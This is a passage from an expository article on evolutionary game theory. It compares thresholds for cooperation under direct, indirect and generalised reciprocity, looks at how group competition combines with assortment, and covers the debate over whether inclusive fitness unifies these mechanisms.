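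Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, reached the same equivalence after recalculating their payoffs, and concluded that the five rules relax the dilemma in only four ways. They add that reciprocity weakens only the temptation to exploit a cooperator, whereas the other three mechanisms also weaken the risk of being exploited. Reciprocity does leave the loss from being exploited unchanged, but that loss matters less as w rises, because two tit-for-tat players gain more from each other.

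Indirect reciprocity can be harder to establish than direct reciprocity, even though the two have the same formula. Discriminators depend on onlookers for their information, and the rules for judging refusals can raise the assortment they need well above the threshold the formula gives.

### When both kinds of reciprocity compete

In 2021, Laura Schmid and colleagues put direct and indirect reciprocity into one model. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) restates and extends its results. In each round, two random members of a population of n play the donation game while everyone else watches. An onlooker mistakes help for refusal, or refusal for help, with probability ε. Direct reciprocators respond to what their partner last did to them, while indirect reciprocators respond to what their partner last did to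 anyone.

Let δ be the chance that the same two players meet again. Full cooperation can then be an equilibrium, in which no single player gains by changing strategy, if δ exceeds c/b for direct reciprocity or

c/[b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)]

for indirect reciprocity. For a population of 50 with b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are:

| Error rate of onlookers (ε) | δ needed, direct | δ needed, indirect |
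|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.079 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | Impossible |

The threshold of 0.010 overstates the advantage of indirect reciprocity because δ counts only meetings between the same two players. At δ = 1/99, a player can expect 1/98 further meetings with each of the 49 others, or half a meeting in all. This corresponds to a one-third chance of meeting anybody again, so the threshold is again c/b. Indirect reciprocity needs as many future meetings as direct reciprocity, but they can be with anyone. That is a large advantage in a big population with accurate onlookers, but it disappears when the error rate reaches (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third here.

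These thresholds apply only to whether cooperation can persist. The strategies that reach them, generous versions of tit-for-tat and image scoring, give a deviating player the same payoff whatever it does, so other strategies can spread by chance.

Outside the donation game, the two kinds of reciprocity also differ in how much players have to know. With the textbook payoffs and no errors, Hübner and colleagues' formula gives a δ of 0.5 for direct reciprocity and 0.02 for indirect reciprocity in a population of 50. But if onlookers make any errors, players who respond only to their partner's last move can no longer sustain cooperation by indirect reciprocity in such games. They must also consider what the other player in that encounter did. Hübner and colleagues proved that this is enough to sustain cooperation in every social dilemma if δ is high and errors are rare.

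Whether a population would evolve these strategies is a separate question. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) adds players who carry over their experience with one partner to others, and examines how often a cooperative population can forgive a refusal without giving defectors an advantage. By its formulas, with 50 players, δ = 0.99, no errors, b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 66% of refusals for direct reciprocity, 67% for indirect reciprocity and 4% for generalised reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity can forgive more than direct reciprocity when δ is below 1 − 2ε. Here δ is roughly the chance of using one's own experience again, and 1 − 2ε is roughly the reliability of what one sees happening to others.

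Pal and colleagues simulated populations of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1, in which players mostly copied successful players. When everyone had to use the same kind of reciprocity and pairs met again half the time, only indirect reciprocity led to cooperation. When pairs met again 99% of the time (δ = 0.99), direct reciprocity led to more cooperation than indirect reciprocity, and generalised reciprocity still led to defection.

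The outcome changed when players could choose among all three kinds. If new strategies were rare, generalised reciprocity usually became the most common and cooperation fell. By chance, equally cooperative generalised reciprocators replaced cooperators who used direct reciprocity, and defectors then replaced the generalised reciprocators. If players tried new strategies about 10% of the time, cooperation through direct reciprocity dominated. At much lower or much higher rates, the three kinds were about equally common and cooperation was near 50%.

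The advantage of direct reciprocity also depends on memory. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated direct and indirect reciprocity on simple networks. Direct reciprocity did better when its memory was unlimited. When its memory was flawed, indirect reciprocity could take over, and the most successful version of indirect reciprocity used information from closed triangles of contacts rather than from any source.

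### Mechanisms in combination

A population can sustain cooperation without meeting any of the rules in Nowak's list if several mechanisms act together. Cooney's model combines assortment within groups with competition between them. It has very many large groups, with no migration between them. Individuals play the donation game within their group with assortment r, and groups with higher average payoffs replace others. L is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

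The outcome also depends on how many groups start with almost all cooperators. Cooney describes this with an exponent, here called h. The share of groups in which defectors make up less than a fraction y shrinks in proportion to y^h as y approaches 0. If every composition is equally common, h is 1, and one group in 100 has more than 99% cooperators. If h is 2, the share may be only one in 10,000.

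Cooperation survives if L exceeds h times the advantage of a lone defector in a group of cooperators, divided by the difference in average payoff between a group of cooperators and a group of defectors. The lone defector earns (1 − r)b and its companions earn b − c, so its advantage is c − rb. The difference between the groups is b − c. The condition is therefore

L > h(c − rb)/(b − c).

Putting the donation game's payoffs into Cooney's formula for general games gives the same result. (One sentence in the paper has the threshold falling as assortment decreases, but the formula and the plots show that it falls as assortment increases.) Above the threshold, the average payoff in the long run is b − c, reduced by the ratio of the threshold to L. With b = 3, c = 1 and h = 1:

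| Assortment within groups (r) | L needed for cooperation | Average payoff at L = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.75 |
| Above 1/3 | None | 2.00 |

Cooperators would die out with only assortment at r = 0.2 or only competition between groups at L = 0.4. Together, the two produce half the highest possible payoff.

When reciprocity is too weak to work alone, it combines with group competition in the same way, with w or q replacing r in the formula. Once w or q exceeds c/b, any competition between groups is enough, provided that some groups start with a large enough share of reciprocators for them to increase there. At w = 0.9, that share is 5.6%. Competition between groups can thus replace assortment between partners in getting reciprocity started. This depends on groups staying different, which Cooney's assumption that nobody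 migrates makes easier.

### One principle or several mechanisms?

Each mechanism directs help towards those who give it. Biologists disagree about whether this makes them versions of one process. Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, argue that it does. They use a form of Hamilton's rule that Queller published in 1985, which compares an individual's genes with its partners' behaviour instead of their genes. For additive payoffs, the relatedness term becomes

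r_h = Cov(own gene, partner's help)/Cov(own gene, own help).

This is the extra help that carriers of the gene receive, divided by the extra help that they give, both compared with non-carriers.

Consider a population in which a share x plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and random pairs play ten rounds. On average, a tit-for-tat player receives help 10x times and a defector x times, a difference of 9x. The tit-for-tat player gives help ten times to its own kind and once to a defector, or 1 + 9x times on average, and the defector gives none. Therefore

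r_h = 9x/(1 + 9x).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this exceeds one third when x is above 5.6%, the same share that tit-for-tat needed at w = 0.9. Because tit-for-tat players stop helping defectors, the gene is assorted with help received even though the partners' genes are not assorted with each other. Fletcher and Zwick checked the rule for a range of benefits, numbers of rounds and starting frequencies, and it predicted every break-even point.

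The rule also covers cooperation between species, such as cleaner fish and the fish they clean, where the partners cannot share a gene for helping by descent. In one of Fletcher and Zwick's simulations, each act of help cost the first species 2 and gave the second only 1.5. Cooperation spread anyway because the second species gave back 5 at a cost of 0.1. Predicting this requires comparing a species' costs with the benefit it receives, not the benefit it provides.

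Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, use a thought experiment to separate assortment from kinship. Two different genes, A and B, each make their carriers produce the same helpful enzyme. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B, and pairs everyone else with each other. A carrier of A never helps another carrier of A, yet both genes spread because each carrier gets help from its partner. On this view, a gene for helping can spread when its carriers meet more helpful behaviour than others do, and kinship is one way this can happen.

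Taylor and Nowak accept that assortment is common to all five mechanisms, but call it "not a mechanism for evolution of cooperation, but the consequence of a mechanism". They ask how a population achieves it. They also object to merging mechanisms such as kin selection and group selection. Kin selection can operate without groups if individuals recognise relatives in a well-mixed population, and group selection can operate without kin if cultural groups of unrelated people compete. They grant that inclusive fitness methods can reproduce some results about reciprocity and groups, but argue that these methods, like evolutionary game theory, are ways of calculating and not causes of cooperation.

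Fletcher and Doebeli agree that the real problem is to find the biological processes that create assortment, but they classify the proposed mechanisms differently. In their account, limited dispersal, recognition and conditional behaviour are causes, whereas kin selection and multilevel selection are partly different ways of counting the same benefits. Counting a benefit when it leaves the giver gives the same answer as counting it when it reaches the receiver. The identical payoffs for kin and groups in the donation game support them on this point. Taylor and Nowak reply that deriving one model's result with another's method doesn't make the processes the same, and that the inclusive fitness derivation of their group rule covers only games like the donation game. Queller's extra term for mutual cooperation removes the second objection for pairs, but not the first.

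Queller's rule is correct for reciprocators at every frequency, but r_h changes with their frequency. It is 0.08 when 1% of the population plays tit-for-tat and 0.47 when 10% does, whereas r for full siblings is one half at any frequency. Predicting whether reciprocators will spread requires w, q and the strategies involved, which the separate rules supply. The single principle is useful for explaining why Nowak's rules for reciprocity cannot cover invasion. As reciprocators become rare, r_h falls toward zero because hardly anyone is there to return their help.

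The single principle also affects what counts as altruism. Many biologists would not count weak altruism as altruism, because the cooperator gains from its own contribution. Fletcher and Doebeli point out that a weak altruist can still earn less than a defector. If every pair has one cooperator and one defector, with b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. Cooperators therefore decline, even though each would earn less by defecting. Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness*, argues that this approach amounts to a new concept of altruism that includes both weak altruism and reciprocity.
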